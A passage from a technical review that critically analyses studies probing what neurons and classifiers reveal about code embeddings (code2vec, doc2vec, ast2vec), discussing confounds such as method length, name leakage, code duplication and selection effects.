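On complexity, ast2vec does best, seven points ahead of doc2vec, which comes second with 82%. code2vec, whose averaging hides the number of branches, reaches only 62%. Saletta and Ferretti call the ast2vec result unsurprising because they built that embedding from the syntax tree. They also plot the activations of its best neuron, which differ clearly between complex and simple methods. But the syntax tree explains only ast2vec's lead over doc2vec, which does well without ever receiving one. code2vec does receive one and still does much worse than doc2vec. Most of what these neurons respond to must therefore be available in plain text. The frequency of words like `if` and `for` would be enough, and the length of the method might be too.

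The results on names are harder to explain. Saletta and Ferretti had expected code2vec to encode information about what methods do, because it is trained to predict their names. But it scores highest only on the label "hash" and the label "hash" or "crypt", and ties with doc2vec on "hash" or "sort". On every other name-based label, it scores at least two points below the better of doc2vec and ast2vec, and the gap is usually much larger. Saletta and Ferretti conclude that doc2vec and ast2vec suit such general applications better. The comparison may be unfair, because code2vec doesn't get the method's own name as input and the other two probably do.

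The single-neuron rule may also be a poor fit for code2vec. Code2vec's training compares the whole vector with a learned vector for every name in a large vocabulary, so it doesn't favor storing the evidence for "sort" in a single dimension. The autoencoder then has to represent each method with about 38 numbers. It reduces its error most by keeping the features that vary most between methods, and the presence of one word in a name is unlikely to be among them.

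Saletta and Ferretti don't explain the 91% on "hash", the highest score in the table. One possible explanation is `hashCode`, a method that every Java class inherits and that programmers usually override with much the same few lines. However, Allamanis, Peng and Sutton had removed overriding methods, which should have excluded most versions of `hashCode`. Their check was approximate, so some may have remained. The neuron can't be responding to cryptography in general, because code2vec scores only 61% on "crypt", which comes from the same field.

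The words "find" and "search" are close to synonyms, so a neuron that recognised searching should do well on both. But doc2vec gets 87% on "find" and 64% on "search", while ast2vec gets 70% and 87%. The neurons seem to detect patterns typical of code that uses one word or the other. For instance, Java programmers often use "find" for fetching records from a database, and that code may look quite different from code that searches through text.

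Saletta and Ferretti combined labels, some with related words and some with unrelated ones, to learn more about the concepts involved, but the results mostly raise doubts. doc2vec scores 87% on "sort" or "find", the same as on "find" alone. If the corpus contains many more "find" methods than "sort" methods, a sample of the combined class consists mostly of "find" methods, and the score is little evidence about sorting. code2vec does better on "hash" or "crypt" (79%) than on "hash" or "sort" (69%), as expected if related words share a neuron. But the same difference would appear if "hash" methods made up a larger share of the "hash" or "crypt" sample than of the "hash" or "sort" sample.

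Saletta and Ferretti say that every real label scored significantly above the best random result, but they don't report a significance test for these differences. The margin is often large, but it is only five points for doc2vec on "locate" and for code2vec on "find" or "locate".

### The 2023 follow-up

In the follow-up, Saletta and Ferretti dropped code2vec. They trained the autoencoders on the same 11 projects but took the test methods from Java-med, a collection that Alon, Brody and colleagues (2018) divided by project in *code2seq*. Java-med covers nearly 1,000 projects and about 3.8 million methods, so the test code is much more varied.

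| Label | doc2vec | ast2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 52% |
| Complexity of at least 10 | 81% | 84% |
| "test" in the name | 63% | 71% |
| "daemon" in the name | 70% | 68% |
| Takes an array and returns an array | 64% | 65% |
| Returns an array | 59% | 64% |

The complexity result holds on the new code. doc2vec loses one point and ast2vec five, which narrows the gap between them from seven points to three. ast2vec may have benefited in 2021 from test methods that resembled its training data. But the networks and samples also changed, and a three-point gap could be noise if the sample has only 600 methods.

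For the array labels, Saletta and Ferretti kept only methods that take at least one argument and return a value. The first array label in the table separates methods that both take and return an array, which might sort or filter it, from all the others. The second separates methods that return an array from those that return a single element.

These scores are low for a property that is so easy to see. The return type is in the first line of the method, and a parser gives it its own node, yet the best ast2vec neuron detects it only 64% of the time. Complexity is much harder to judge by eye, but its score is twenty points higher. The likely reason is that complex and simple methods differ in nearly everything, including length, vocabulary and nesting, while an array in the header changes only a token or two. An autoencoder with 30 neurons in its middle layer can lose such a detail with little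 increase in reconstruction error. The low scores may therefore come from the autoencoder as much as from the embeddings.

### One good neuron or many

In the 2023 results, the best neurons for doc2vec and ast2vec are almost equally accurate on complexity, but 39 of the 330 neurons exceed 80% accuracy with ast2vec and only one does with doc2vec. For most labels, most neurons in both networks score between 50% and 55%.

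The 80% cut-off exaggerates the contrast because doc2vec's best neuron reaches only 81%, which leaves little room for others to pass. A 75% cut-off would have been fairer. The 39 neurons are also different combinations of the same 30 middle values, so they aren't 39 separate confirmations.

Still, the number of neurons that track complexity adds information beyond the best score. An autoencoder's neurons encode whatever varies most across its input. If more than a tenth of them track complexity, then complexity, or something closely tied to it such as length, is one of the main ways ast2vec vectors differ from each other. In doc2vec vectors it seems to be a smaller or more scattered part of the variation. A developer who wants a single neuron to flag complex methods could use either embedding, but a search for near neighbours should group methods by complexity more strongly with ast2vec.

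### Ranking neurons without labels

The tests above started from labels, but Saletta and Ferretti also picked out interesting neurons without using any label and then looked at what activates them.

Saletta and Ferretti first ranked neurons by correlation, a method that Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) had used on language models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. The assumption is that a neuron matters if separately trained networks all develop a similar one. Saletta and Ferretti trained 30 autoencoders on different random samples of ast2vec vectors and scored each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another network. The scores didn't help, because many of the highest belonged to neurons that correlate perfectly only because they almost never activate. Most of the rest lay between 0.4 and 0.6, which Saletta and Ferretti considered too weak to use. Dalvi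 and colleagues had also removed their top-ranked neurons to see whether the network got worse, a check that the code experiments lack.

Saletta and Ferretti then turned to entropy, which measures how varied a neuron's activations are. They divided the range of activations into 1,000 equal intervals, ran 10,000 methods through the network and counted how many fell into each interval. If pᵢ is the probability of interval i, the entropy is

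H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is 0 for a neuron that always gives the same output, and high for one whose outputs spread evenly over many intervals.

Both papers describe getting the probabilities by applying a softmax to the counts, which is odd because the natural choice is the share of methods in each interval. Suppose a neuron is silent on 8,500 of the 10,000 methods and its activations on the other 1,500 are spread evenly over 150 intervals, 10 in each. With plain shares, its entropy is 1.17 (using natural logarithms). With a softmax, the entropy would be 0, because exp(8500) is so much larger than exp(10) that the silent interval would get practically all the probability. The 2023 paper plots a mostly silent neuron with an entropy of 1.06, so the published values seem to come from plain shares.

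In both papers, the neurons fall into three rough groups. Many almost never activate, so their entropy is at or near 0. Another large group has high entropy, with values that form a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A smaller group lies in between and activates on only some of the methods.

In 2021, Saletta and Ferretti favoured the small group of neurons with entropies between 0.03 and 1, and considered high-entropy neurons "barely useful for characterising program properties". In 2023, by contrast, they described high-entropy neurons as generally the most interesting, and found that every neuron that had scored above 80% on complexity had an entropy above 3. However, some high-entropy neurons did badly on complexity.

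The two judgements can both be right because they concern different tasks. A neuron that rarely activates may identify a small, unusual group of methods, but it can't do well on a balanced test unless it activates on most of the positive class. If it activates on 20% of the positive methods and on no negative ones, its accuracy is only 60%.

The complexity neurons that passed 80% have high entropy, so they must respond in varying degrees even to ordinary short methods. The average method in Java-med has about six lines, which rarely leaves room for nine decisions. A neuron that stayed inactive until a method reached a complexity of 10 would therefore be inactive on most of a random sample and have low entropy. The activation of the high-entropy neurons seems to vary with some graded quantity, which could be complexity, length or a mixture of such things.

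### What activates the low-entropy neurons

In 2021, Saletta and Ferretti picked nine low-entropy neurons and looked up the methods that activated them most. For one neuron, all the top methods came from a single project, Liferay Portal, and from classes that store and retrieve records. Their names follow a few templates, such as `findByU_C_T_S` and `getByUuid_PrevAndNext`. Saletta and Ferretti take the names as a hint that the methods share a purpose. The methods do share a purpose, but they also share a codebase and a house style, and the neuron could be responding to either of those. The same templates might help explain doc2vec's 87% on "find", if many of the sampled "find" methods came from Liferay.

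Another neuron's top ten methods came from five projects, and Saletta and Ferretti could not say what the methods had in common, even after reading the source code. At least six of the ten have names that begin with "test", which may be a clue or may only reflect how many test methods such projects contain. The researchers admit that they could not explicitly define the properties behind the clusters, and argue instead that the groups don't look random. That is clearly true of the Liferay group, but to show it for the other group, they would have needed to compare it with ten randomly chosen methods.

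More recent work on large language models uses entropy in a way that is easier to interpret. Researchers measure how often a neuron activates on each of several programming languages and compute the entropy over the languages. A low value means that the neuron responds mainly to one or a few of them. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses this method and identifies language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most of the languages tested, but none for Java or C#, which the model represents much like other languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also reports neurons specialised for single languages, along with others that are used for code in general. In these studies the labels are certain and the researchers know what they are looking for, but a program's language is also much easier to recognise than its purpose.

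### Comparing neurons with each other

The 2023 paper adds a test of whether two neurons pick out the same methods. Saletta and Ferretti treat the methods that activate a neuron most as the neuron's "concept". To check whether neuron B follows the concept of neuron A, they:

1. sort the methods by A's activation and cut the list into thirds;
2. discard the middle third;
3. draw random samples of equal size from the bottom and top thirds;
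4. record B's activations on both samples;
5. apply the Mann–Whitney U test to see whether B's activations are lower on the bottom sample.

The Mann–Whitney test pairs every value in the top sample with every value in the other sample and counts how often the top sample's value is larger. If B is unrelated to A, this should happen in about half the pairs. Saletta and Ferretti counted a result as a success when the p-value was below 0.01.

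Saletta and Ferretti ran the test on every pair of neurons in the ast2vec network. It tended to succeed when both neurons had high entropy. The neuron most accurate on complexity never matched a low-entropy neuron, and its matches with other neurons correlated with their accuracy on complexity. Saletta and Ferretti infer that high-entropy neurons can approximate each other's classifications, while low-entropy neurons represent rarer concepts.

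Part of this pattern may come from the procedure. If A is silent on 85% of methods, those methods tie at 0 in the sorted list and fill all of the bottom third and more than half of the top third. The two samples then barely represent A's concept, so even a neuron with a very similar concept could fail to match it.

A success is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test detects a difference between two distributions, and with enough data it can detect a tiny one. Suppose each sample has 1,000 methods and the value from the top sample is larger in 55% of pairs. The p-value is then far below 0.01. But if both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold on B would agree with A on only about 54% of the methods.

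## What else could explain the single-neuron scores

If one neuron sorts methods by complexity with 89% accuracy, its activation correlates with complexity in that sample of Java code, but the reasons could have little to do with program structure. The score could be partly luck, the input could contain the label, the sample could hold many copies of the same code, or the neuron could be responding to length. Saletta and Ferretti tested only for luck. The other explanations have to be judged from the design of their experiments and from other researchers' figures, so most of the estimates below are inferred rather than measured.

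### Luck and selection

Choosing the best neuron and threshold on the same sample used to compute the published accuracy inflates the single-neuron scores. Similarly, if 330 people each guessed 600 coin tosses, the best guesser's accuracy would be well above 50% by chance.

The best of 330 useless neurons would score about 56% by chance if their scores were independent. For a useless neuron that puts half of 600 methods in each class, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600), or about 2 percentage points, and the best of 330 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.9 standard errors above the mean. Choosing the threshold freely for each neuron raises the best score to about 57%.

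| Methods per class | Standard error for one useless neuron | Best of 330, one fixed threshold each | Best of 330, any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 points | 60% | 62% |
| 300 | 2.0 points | 56% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 53% | 54% |

With ten thresholds per neuron, the result should fall between the last two columns, or lower if most thresholds lie where there are few methods.

Saletta and Ferretti answer this worry with the test on random labels, where the best neurons reached only 52% to 54%. That is less than the 56% expected from the best of 330 independent neurons. One likely reason is that the neurons are far from independent. The network computes 300 of them from the 30 in the middle layer, and 30 independent neurons would reach about 54%. In the follow-up, Saletta and Ferretti also found that only about half of the ast2vec neurons had high entropy.

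The other, more troubling possible reason is that the random test used a larger sample than the tests on rare words. Any method can get a random label, but few methods have "crypt" in their names. The 2023 paper gives a minimum of 300 methods per class, and the 2021 paper gives no sample sizes. If the samples for rare words were smaller, 54% is too low a baseline for them.

This matters for the seven of the 36 scores on real labels in 2021 that are 60% or lower. The assumptions most favourable to luck are 330 independent neurons, each with its ideal threshold. Under these assumptions, with 300 methods per class, luck would produce a best score of 58% or more in about one experiment in seven, 59% or more in one in fifty, and 60% or more in one in five hundred. Most of the seven scores would then be hard to attribute to chance. With 100 methods per class, however, a best score of 60% would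 be ordinary even if no neuron carried information about the label.

Selection can't account for the scores between 82% and 91% at any of these sample sizes, though it inflates them slightly. For the neuron with 89% accuracy on 600 methods, the standard error is only 1.3 points, so its true accuracy is probably within two or three points of the published score.

A cleaner test would choose the neuron and threshold on half of the sample and score them on the other half. Another option is to shuffle the labels of each sample a thousand times and see how often the best neuron beats the real score. This would account for the sample size and for the overlap between neurons, which the single random-label score for each embedding can't do. (The control tasks that researchers later used with probes build on a similar idea.)

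### Thresholds that work in one direction

Because the rule counts only high activations as positive, it misses neurons whose activation falls as complexity rises. A neuron that is active on 90% of simple methods and 20% of complex ones would be 85% accurate if its predictions were reversed, but the procedure gives it a score of about 50%.

In 2023, Saletta and Ferretti compared pairs of neurons and pointed out that if one is high where the other is low, reversing one neuron's classification approximates the other's. They didn't apply the same reasoning to the labels.

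This flaw can only lower scores, so it can't explain the high ones. It probably doesn't lower the best scores much. The layers after the middle have 300 neurons with weights of either sign, so a quantity that makes some neurons rise should make others fall. The flaw could have more effect on the number of good neurons. The 39 ast2vec neurons and one doc2vec neuron that passed 80% on complexity all rise with it, and nobody has reported how many would pass by falling. Allowing both directions would double the number of tries but raise the best score of useless neurons by less than half a point.

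### The method's own name

The input to doc2vec and ast2vec may have included the method's own name, unlike the input to code2vec. Saletta and Ferretti don't describe a step that removes the name, and Saletta doesn't describe one in the thesis either.

The dataset's safeguard probably didn't help. In *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code*, Allamanis, Peng and Sutton replaced every token identical to the method's name with a special marker, for instance where a method calls itself. They also split all names into lower-case parts. A parser can't build a Java syntax tree from these parts, so Saletta and Ferretti must have worked from ordinary source code, which still contains the names.

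So the input to doc2vec and ast2vec probably included the names from which the name-based labels were derived. If a neuron could simply pick up the name, every name-based label would score well, but doc2vec reaches only 59% on "locate" and ast2vec only 60% on "hash". The likely reason is that both embeddings treat each name as a single word. doc2vec doesn't use the spelling that `sortByName` and `sortedCopy` share, and names that occur only a few times may be dropped from the vocabulary. The leak should therefore help most with names that recur many times in full. It can't explain the high name-based scores by itself, but it could explain part of the lead that doc2vec and ast2vec have over code2vec on most of these labels. It has little bearing on the complexity scores.

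Removing the name from the header would not fully solve the problem, because parts of the name often appear in the body too. In the data of Allamanis, Peng and Sutton, about 35% of the parts do. One of their examples is `setUseBrowserCache`, whose body is a single assignment to `useBrowserCache`, so every part of the name except "set" can be copied from the body.

They also tried a simple baseline, tf-idf, which counts the word parts in a method and gives rare ones more weight. It then outputs the name of the most similar method in the training data. It uses no syntax tree and ignores word order, yet its F1 was 40.0, compared with 33.6 for a standard neural model and 44.7 for the best model they built. A good score on "find" or "search" may therefore reflect shared vocabulary, for code2vec as much as for the other two. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to remove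 the name from the header, then also mask the other identifiers, and measure the drop in score each time.

### Copied code and house style

Programmers copy a lot of code, and copies distort test results. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) measured how common duplicates are. He counted two files as near-duplicates if their sets of identifiers and literal values overlapped by at least 80%, with a slightly looser limit when repetitions counted too. Duplicates made up 4.7% of files in Java-Small, the 11 projects that Saletta and Ferretti used, and 20.2% in the much larger Java-Large.

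Allamanis trained code2vec on a reshuffled Java-Large. Its F1 for predicting method names was 50.98 when the test set included files with near-copies in the training set, and 44.71 when those files were removed.

The 4.7% duplication rate is for whole files, so it may understate the problem for the single-neuron test. Allamanis notes that duplication might look worse if each sample were a single function. Two files can differ overall and still contain several nearly identical methods. Such methods often have nearly identical names, so a name-based label puts them in the same class.

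Copies cause a different problem here than in Allamanis's experiment. 300 methods with many copies among them provide fewer than 300 independent pieces of evidence, even though the autoencoder never sees a label and so can't memorise the right answer for a copied method. If the 300 positive methods form 100 families of three near-copies, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.9 points, and the best of 330 useless neurons reaches about 58% instead of 56%. Assigning labels to individual methods at random hides this effect, because it scatters each family over both classes. A fair control would shuffle labels by whole family or whole project.

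`hashCode`, the suspected source of code2vec's 91% on "hash", is probably the best example of stereotyped code in Java. A typical version looks like this:

```
public int hashCode() {
    int result = id;
    result = 31 * result + name.hashCode();
    return result;
}
```

Multiplying by 31 is a widespread convention in `hashCode` methods, and the body contains the word "hash" even if the header is hidden. When a classifier can use the whole vector, code2vec identifies `hashCode` almost perfectly. The filter against overriding methods should have kept most versions of `hashCode` out of the sample, but if Saletta and Ferretti went back to the original source files, as the parsing suggests, those methods may have been included again.

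The scores on combined labels are consistent with a neuron that detects only "hash" methods. A neuron that identifies "hash" methods with 91% accuracy on balanced classes fires on them 82 percentage points more often than on other methods. Such a neuron might fire on "crypt" and "sort" methods at the same rate as on unrelated methods. It would then score 79% on "hash" or "crypt" if 71% of that class were "hash" methods, and 69% on "hash" or "sort" if 46% were, and both proportions are plausible.

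The "find" results may similarly reflect code from Liferay Portal, the project whose finder methods made up the entire top ten of one ast2vec neuron. Liferay's code is unusually repetitive, judging by the tf-idf baseline's F1 of 59.6 on it, the highest of the ten projects in the comparison. A neuron that fired only on Liferay's finder methods would score 87% on "find" if they made up 74% of the "find" sample, and 75% if they made up half. Saletta and Ferretti don't say which projects their samples came from, so the published data can't settle whether doc2vec's 87% arose this way. Drawing both classes from the same projects in equal proportions would settle it.

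The more varied code in the follow-up would have been a good way to check whether house style explains the single-neuron scores, but Saletta and Ferretti didn't test "find" on it.

### Length instead of complexity

Each decision in a method adds code, so complex methods tend to be long. Researchers have disputed how closely complexity and length are related since the 1970s. *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 33 papers that compared cyclomatic complexity with lines of code. Most reported a strong linear relationship, with an R² above 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line can predict from the other. Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. A 1984 study found no correlation across 517 pieces of Fortran code, then sorted them into five groups by size, averaged each group,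 and reported an R² of 0.94 for the five averages.

Landman and colleagues then measured 17.6 million Java methods, leaving out comments, blank lines and test code. The R² between length and complexity was only 0.40, partly because of a few enormous methods, many of them generated by software. It rose to 0.59 when they removed the longest 0.1% of methods, and was 0.68 when they took logarithms of both quantities. The rank correlation, which measures only how consistently longer methods are more complex, was 0.80. They concluded that complexity is not redundant with length. A 2017 corrigendum by Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues fixed small errors in the figures for C and in some fitted lines, but did not change the conclusions.

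Method length could explain the neuron scores even if its relationship with complexity isn't linear. A two-class test needs only a cut-off that puts most complex methods on one side and most simple ones on the other, and the same data suggest that length provides one. In the Java corpus, 97% of methods have a complexity below 10, and 75% have nine lines or fewer. A method with nine or more decisions will rarely fit into nine lines, so nearly all of the short methods are simple, and they make up about 77% (75/97) of the simple class. The rule "ten lines or more means complex" would then classify almost every complex method and 77% of the simple ones correctly, for an accuracy of about 89% on balanced classes.

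That equals the score of the best ast2vec neuron in 2021 and is higher than every other complexity score in the two papers. The estimate comes from a different collection of Java code, and it assumes that Saletta and Ferretti drew their simple methods at random. Even so, it is a strong reason to doubt that the complexity scores show anything beyond length. The ranking of the embeddings doesn't help to separate length from branching, because code2vec's averaging hides both.

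An experimenter could test a length-only baseline in an afternoon by counting the lines in the same methods and finding the cut-off that best separates complex methods from simple ones. If the baseline scored far below 89%, the ast2vec neuron would have to be using something other than length. If it matched the neuron, the score would be no evidence that the neuron responds to structure, although it might still be responding to decisions. Comparing complex and simple methods of equal length would test this. Java has plenty of both, since one long method may be full of branches and another may just set forty fields in a row. Among methods of 20 lines or more, Landman and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.50 between length and complexity. Any accuracy above chance on pairs of equal length would have to come from something other than length.

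Length could also explain some of the name-based scores. Half of the methods in the Java corpus have three lines or fewer, and most of these do little more than read or set a value. If four out of five "sort" methods were longer than three lines, length alone would identify them with 65% accuracy. Several of the published scores are no higher than that, so a weak score can be statistically significant without being evidence that the neuron encodes anything about sorting. For length alone to reach 87% on "find", nearly every "find" method would have to be among the longest quarter of methods, which seems unlikely.

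### The autoencoder between the embedding and the test

The neurons belong to the autoencoder, not to the embeddings. The autoencoder gets all its information from the embedding, so a high score is evidence about the embedding, but a low score may only mean that the autoencoder lost information that the embedding contained.

Saletta and Ferretti report no reconstruction error for any of their autoencoders, so readers cannot tell how much of each embedding the middle layer preserved. If the code2vec autoencoder reproduced its input worse than the other two, code2vec would score lower for that reason alone.

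The autoencoder also favours whatever varies most between vectors, which may well be length. If doc2vec and ast2vec vectors grow with the length of the method, as their construction suggests, we would expect high scores on complexity and low scores on most names and on array types, whatever else the original vectors contained.

Training the autoencoder may also have contributed nothing to the scores, because one of the 300 numbers in the embedding may already have separated complex methods from simple ones just as well. Saletta and Ferretti write that some neurons "autonomously build internal representations" of program properties. They could have tested whether training mattered by applying the same threshold rule to those 300 numbers and to an autoencoder with random, untrained weights. Le and colleagues had made a similar comparison for their face detector.

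Finally, each score comes from one trained network. Training starts from random weights, so a second run could produce a different best neuron. Saletta and Ferretti already had 30 ast2vec autoencoders from their correlation analysis. They could have measured the accuracy of the best neuron in each to check whether a gap such as 70% against 77% is larger than the variation between runs.

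## Classifiers trained on whole embedding vectors

A classifier that uses the whole vector can add up evidence that is too weak to detect in any one dimension. The simplest kind gives each of the *d* numbers a weight and compares the sum with a threshold:

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d + b, with the answer "yes" if s > 0

Suppose each of code2vec's 384 numbers follows a bell curve in both classes, and the two averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best threshold on any single number is then right 54% of the time, no better than Saletta and Ferretti's best neurons did on random labels. But if the 384 numbers vary independently, the class averages of their sum differ by 3.9 standard deviations, and a threshold on the sum is right more than 97% of the time. In a real embedding, the dimensions contain much of the same information, so the gain is smaller.

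A weighted sum can also subtract one dimension from another. If one dimension rises with both a method's length and its number of branches, and another rises only with length, neither alone can pick out densely branched code, but the difference between them can.

A classifier trained on the whole vector has to fit a weight for every dimension, so with few labelled examples it will partly fit chance patterns in the sample. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on methods it did not see in training.

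### Ten method names and 47 handcrafted features

In *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings*, Rabin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) compared code2vec's vectors with a short list of features that two of them had chosen by hand. They took the ten most frequent method names in Java-Large, a collection of about 16 million methods, and removed near-duplicates using Allamanis's thresholds. For each name, they trained a classifier on 1,000 methods with that name and 1,000 methods with one of the other nine. The test sets were also balanced and had 670 to 2,504 methods each.

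The classifiers were support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each. The boundary can be curved, so the classifiers can use combinations of dimensions that a weighted sum would miss.

The two researchers chose the features by reading training examples and noting what seemed typical of each name. For `main` they picked printing and the type `String`, and for `get` a return statement and the word "get". This gave 33 yes-or-no features. They added 14 counts, such as the number of lines, loops, decisions and local variables, for a total of 47.

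| Method name | F1, 47 handcrafted features | F1, 384 code2vec dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| `hashCode` | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| `onCreate` | 96.4 | 99.5 |
| `equals` | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| `main` | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| `toString` | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| `setUp` | 91.9 | 96.6 |
| `get` | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| `execute` | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| `init` | 83.7 | 88.1 |
| `run` | 68.0 | 72.3 |
| Average | 90.2 | 93.2 |

On average, code2vec leads by three points. Its error rate is 6.3%, compared with 9.9%, or about a third lower.

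Nearly all of that lead comes from names other than `hashCode` and `equals`. On those two, the handcrafted features leave almost no room for improvement, because a few clues are enough to recognise such stereotyped methods. The clues apparently did not include the method's own name in the header, since the yes-or-no features alone reached 95.7 on `hashCode` and would have reached 100 with the name.

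The handcrafted features do better only on `get`, where the precision and recall figures imply a difference of about eight methods out of 670. That difference could easily be due to chance.

`run` is hard for both classifiers. Java programmers write a `run` method for any task that runs in its own thread, so its body can contain almost anything. F1 is misleading here. A score of 68.0 is barely above the 66.7 of a classifier that always predicts "yes", but accuracy, calculated from precision and recall, is 69% for the handcrafted features and 76% for code2vec. On `execute`, accuracy is 81% and 90%. These gaps are far too large to be chance on test sets of 1,558 and 702 methods, so the two names are the study's best evidence that code2vec's vectors contain information the 47 features lack.

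Code2vec also had a large advantage unrelated to its use of syntax trees. Its designers trained it to predict method names, so a weighted sum that picks out `hashCode` is close to what the network already computes. Three points is a small gap given that code2vec learned from millions of methods, while the handcrafted features come from two people reading examples of ten names.

A small gain over simple features implies that the task is easy to solve from a few words and counts, so a high score on it is not evidence that the embedding represents what the code does. The 384 numbers may still contain much more than the 47 features do, because two classifiers can reach similar scores from different evidence, and code2vec's vectors also work for thousands of names that nobody has studied by hand. To measure what the embedding adds, an experimenter could train one classifier on the 47 features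 and another on those features plus the 384 dimensions. Any gain would have to come from information that the simple features miss. Rabin and colleagues did not try this combination.

They also didn't classify methods by cyclomatic complexity, so it is unclear whether code2vec scored 62% on complexity in the single-neuron test because its vectors lack the information or because they spread it over many dimensions. However, adding the 14 counts to the 33 yes-or-no features raised F1 by five points on `setUp` and six on `run`, which shows that size and structure help to identify names.

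### The token and character baselines

Rabin and colleagues also trained two neural networks directly on the program text. The network trained on tokens reached an average F1 of 63.4, and the one trained on characters reached 30.6. The researchers conclude that the handcrafted features outperformed both networks by a large margin.

That comparison is almost certainly invalid, because the two networks seem to have been tested on a much harder task, picking the right name out of ten. The character network averaged 38.7% accuracy, well below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced two-way task.

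The token network's precision and recall for `setUp` cannot both come from the two-way test set, which has 712 methods with that name and 712 without. A recall of 89.2% means the network found 635 of the 712. With a precision of 42.9%, it must have answered `setUp` 1,479 times in all, and 844 of those answers were wrong. But the two-way test set has only 712 methods that it could mislabel as `setUp`.

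The same calculation for the other names gives 7,073 answers in total. The ten test sets together contain 7,100 methods with the right names, so the numbers closely fit a single ten-way test, with wrong guesses of `init` making up the missing 27 answers.

On this reading, the token network, which was trained on plain text, got 65% of the 7,100 methods right, compared with 18% for always guessing the most common name. However, it recognised none of the 1,252 `init` methods. The study has no two-way classifier trained on tokens, so we can't tell from it how much code2vec gains over plain text.

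### How far the information is spread over the dimensions

To see how much each dimension contributes, Rabin and colleagues computed its information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the class once you know the value of that dimension:

gain = H(class) − H(class | value)

Here H is the entropy. With two balanced classes, H(class) is 1 bit, so the gain ranges from 0 for an irrelevant dimension to 1 for one that determines the class completely.

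For `equals`, a few handcrafted features have a high gain and most have very little. This is expected, since only four of the 33 were chosen with `equals` in mind. The code2vec dimensions have higher gains on average, and those gains are distributed symmetrically, so the evidence is not concentrated in a few dimensions.

They then kept only the quarter of the dimensions with the highest gain and trained new classifiers for two of the ten names.

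| Features | `main`: all | `main`: best quarter | `setUp`: all | `setUp`: best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec (384) | 98.6 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Handcrafted, yes or no (33) | 95.7 | 93.5 | 86.9 | 80.1 |

Code2vec loses almost nothing. Rabin and colleagues suggest that much of the vector may be unnecessary for this kind of classification, so the embedding could be smaller.

The comparison with the handcrafted features is uneven because keeping a quarter of each set leaves 96 of the 384 embedding dimensions but only about eight of the 33 handcrafted features. A fairer test would give both classifiers the same number of features. The result also doesn't show whether the classifier needs the best 96 dimensions in particular. If it did just as well on 96 random dimensions, or on the 288 that Rabin and colleagues discarded, the information it uses would be spread redundantly across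 the whole vector. If it did much worse, that information would be mainly in the best quarter.

Either way, the evidence for a name is spread across many dimensions, which helps explain why code2vec did so poorly when Saletta and Ferretti tested one neuron at a time.

### Types of security weakness

The same vectors from ast2vec, Saletta and Ferretti's own embedding, can look very different under two tests. In the doctoral thesis, Saletta applied ast2vec to the Juliet Test Suite, a set of Java programs that the US National Security Agency developed to test tools that search code for flaws. Each program is labeled with its type of weakness, such as SQL injection (where an attacker slips database commands into an input field) or integer overflow.

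The first test used no classifier, only the silhouette score that also guided the choice of the reference model. If *a* is a program's average distance to others of its own type and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other type, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The reference model, with 300 numbers and full identifiers, had a mean of 0.057, so a program was only about 6% closer to its own type than to the nearest other one. Identifiers helped only when the vector was large enough. With ten numbers, the mean was negative either way, and slightly worse with identifiers (−0.137 against −0.129).

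The scores also varied by vulnerability type. Path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, had a mean score of 0.173, while uncontrolled format strings had a mean score of −0.004.

Saletta then trained classifiers on the vectors, using the eight types with at least 300 examples. The best, a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, got over 96% right. Always guessing integer overflow, the most common type, would have been right roughly 40% of the time.

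A classifier can reach 96% accuracy even when the mean silhouette is near zero. The silhouette weights all directions in the vector space equally, so variation unrelated to the weakness can outweigh the variation related to it, whereas a classifier learns which directions to ignore. Saletta also noticed, in a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, that programs of one type formed several small clusters instead of one large one. Such a type gets a poor silhouette score because its members are far apart on average, but a classifier only has to learn where each cluster is.

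The 96% may overstate how much ast2vec encodes about weaknesses, because the classifier could have recognised the templates the programs were made from instead. The Juliet programs are synthetic, and Saletta acknowledges that they often share their whole structure and differ only in single instructions, values or small fragments. Saletta split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so programs made from the same template probably ended up in both sets. Saletta argues that this is not a real concern for a general study of what ast2vec captures, but that a study of its ability to classify security flaws would need deeper analysis. Keeping all programs from one template in the same set would have been a simple improvement.

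Even without templates, the task might be easy, because the names of library calls may identify most of the weakness types. Code that is open to SQL injection has to call a database, and code open to path traversal has to open a file. Saletta reports no baseline that uses only names. All eight classes also contain only programs with a weakness, so the classifier never had to distinguish flawed code from sound code.

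The mistakes in a second experiment, with 13 narrower types of flaw, suggest that the vectors capture the topic of a program better than the details of its flaw. A support vector machine correctly classified only 68% of the programs with absolute path traversal, and labelled most of the rest as relative path traversal. It correctly classified 76% of the integer underflows, and labelled most of the others as integer overflows. An overflow and an underflow can differ by a single operator or bound, but a programmer would need to know which it was to fix the code. The classifier also confused flaws that are less closely related, labelling 20% of the programs that divide by zero as integer overflows.

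### Vectors reused for other tasks

If an embedding captures general properties of code, it should help with tasks it was not trained for. Kang, Bissyandé and Lo tested this on three tasks in *Assessing the Generalizability of code2vec Token Embeddings*. They used the 128-number vectors that code2vec learns for individual names and values at the leaves of the syntax tree, rather than its vectors for whole methods. Their results are therefore evidence about only one part of the embedding, without the paths or the attention weights.

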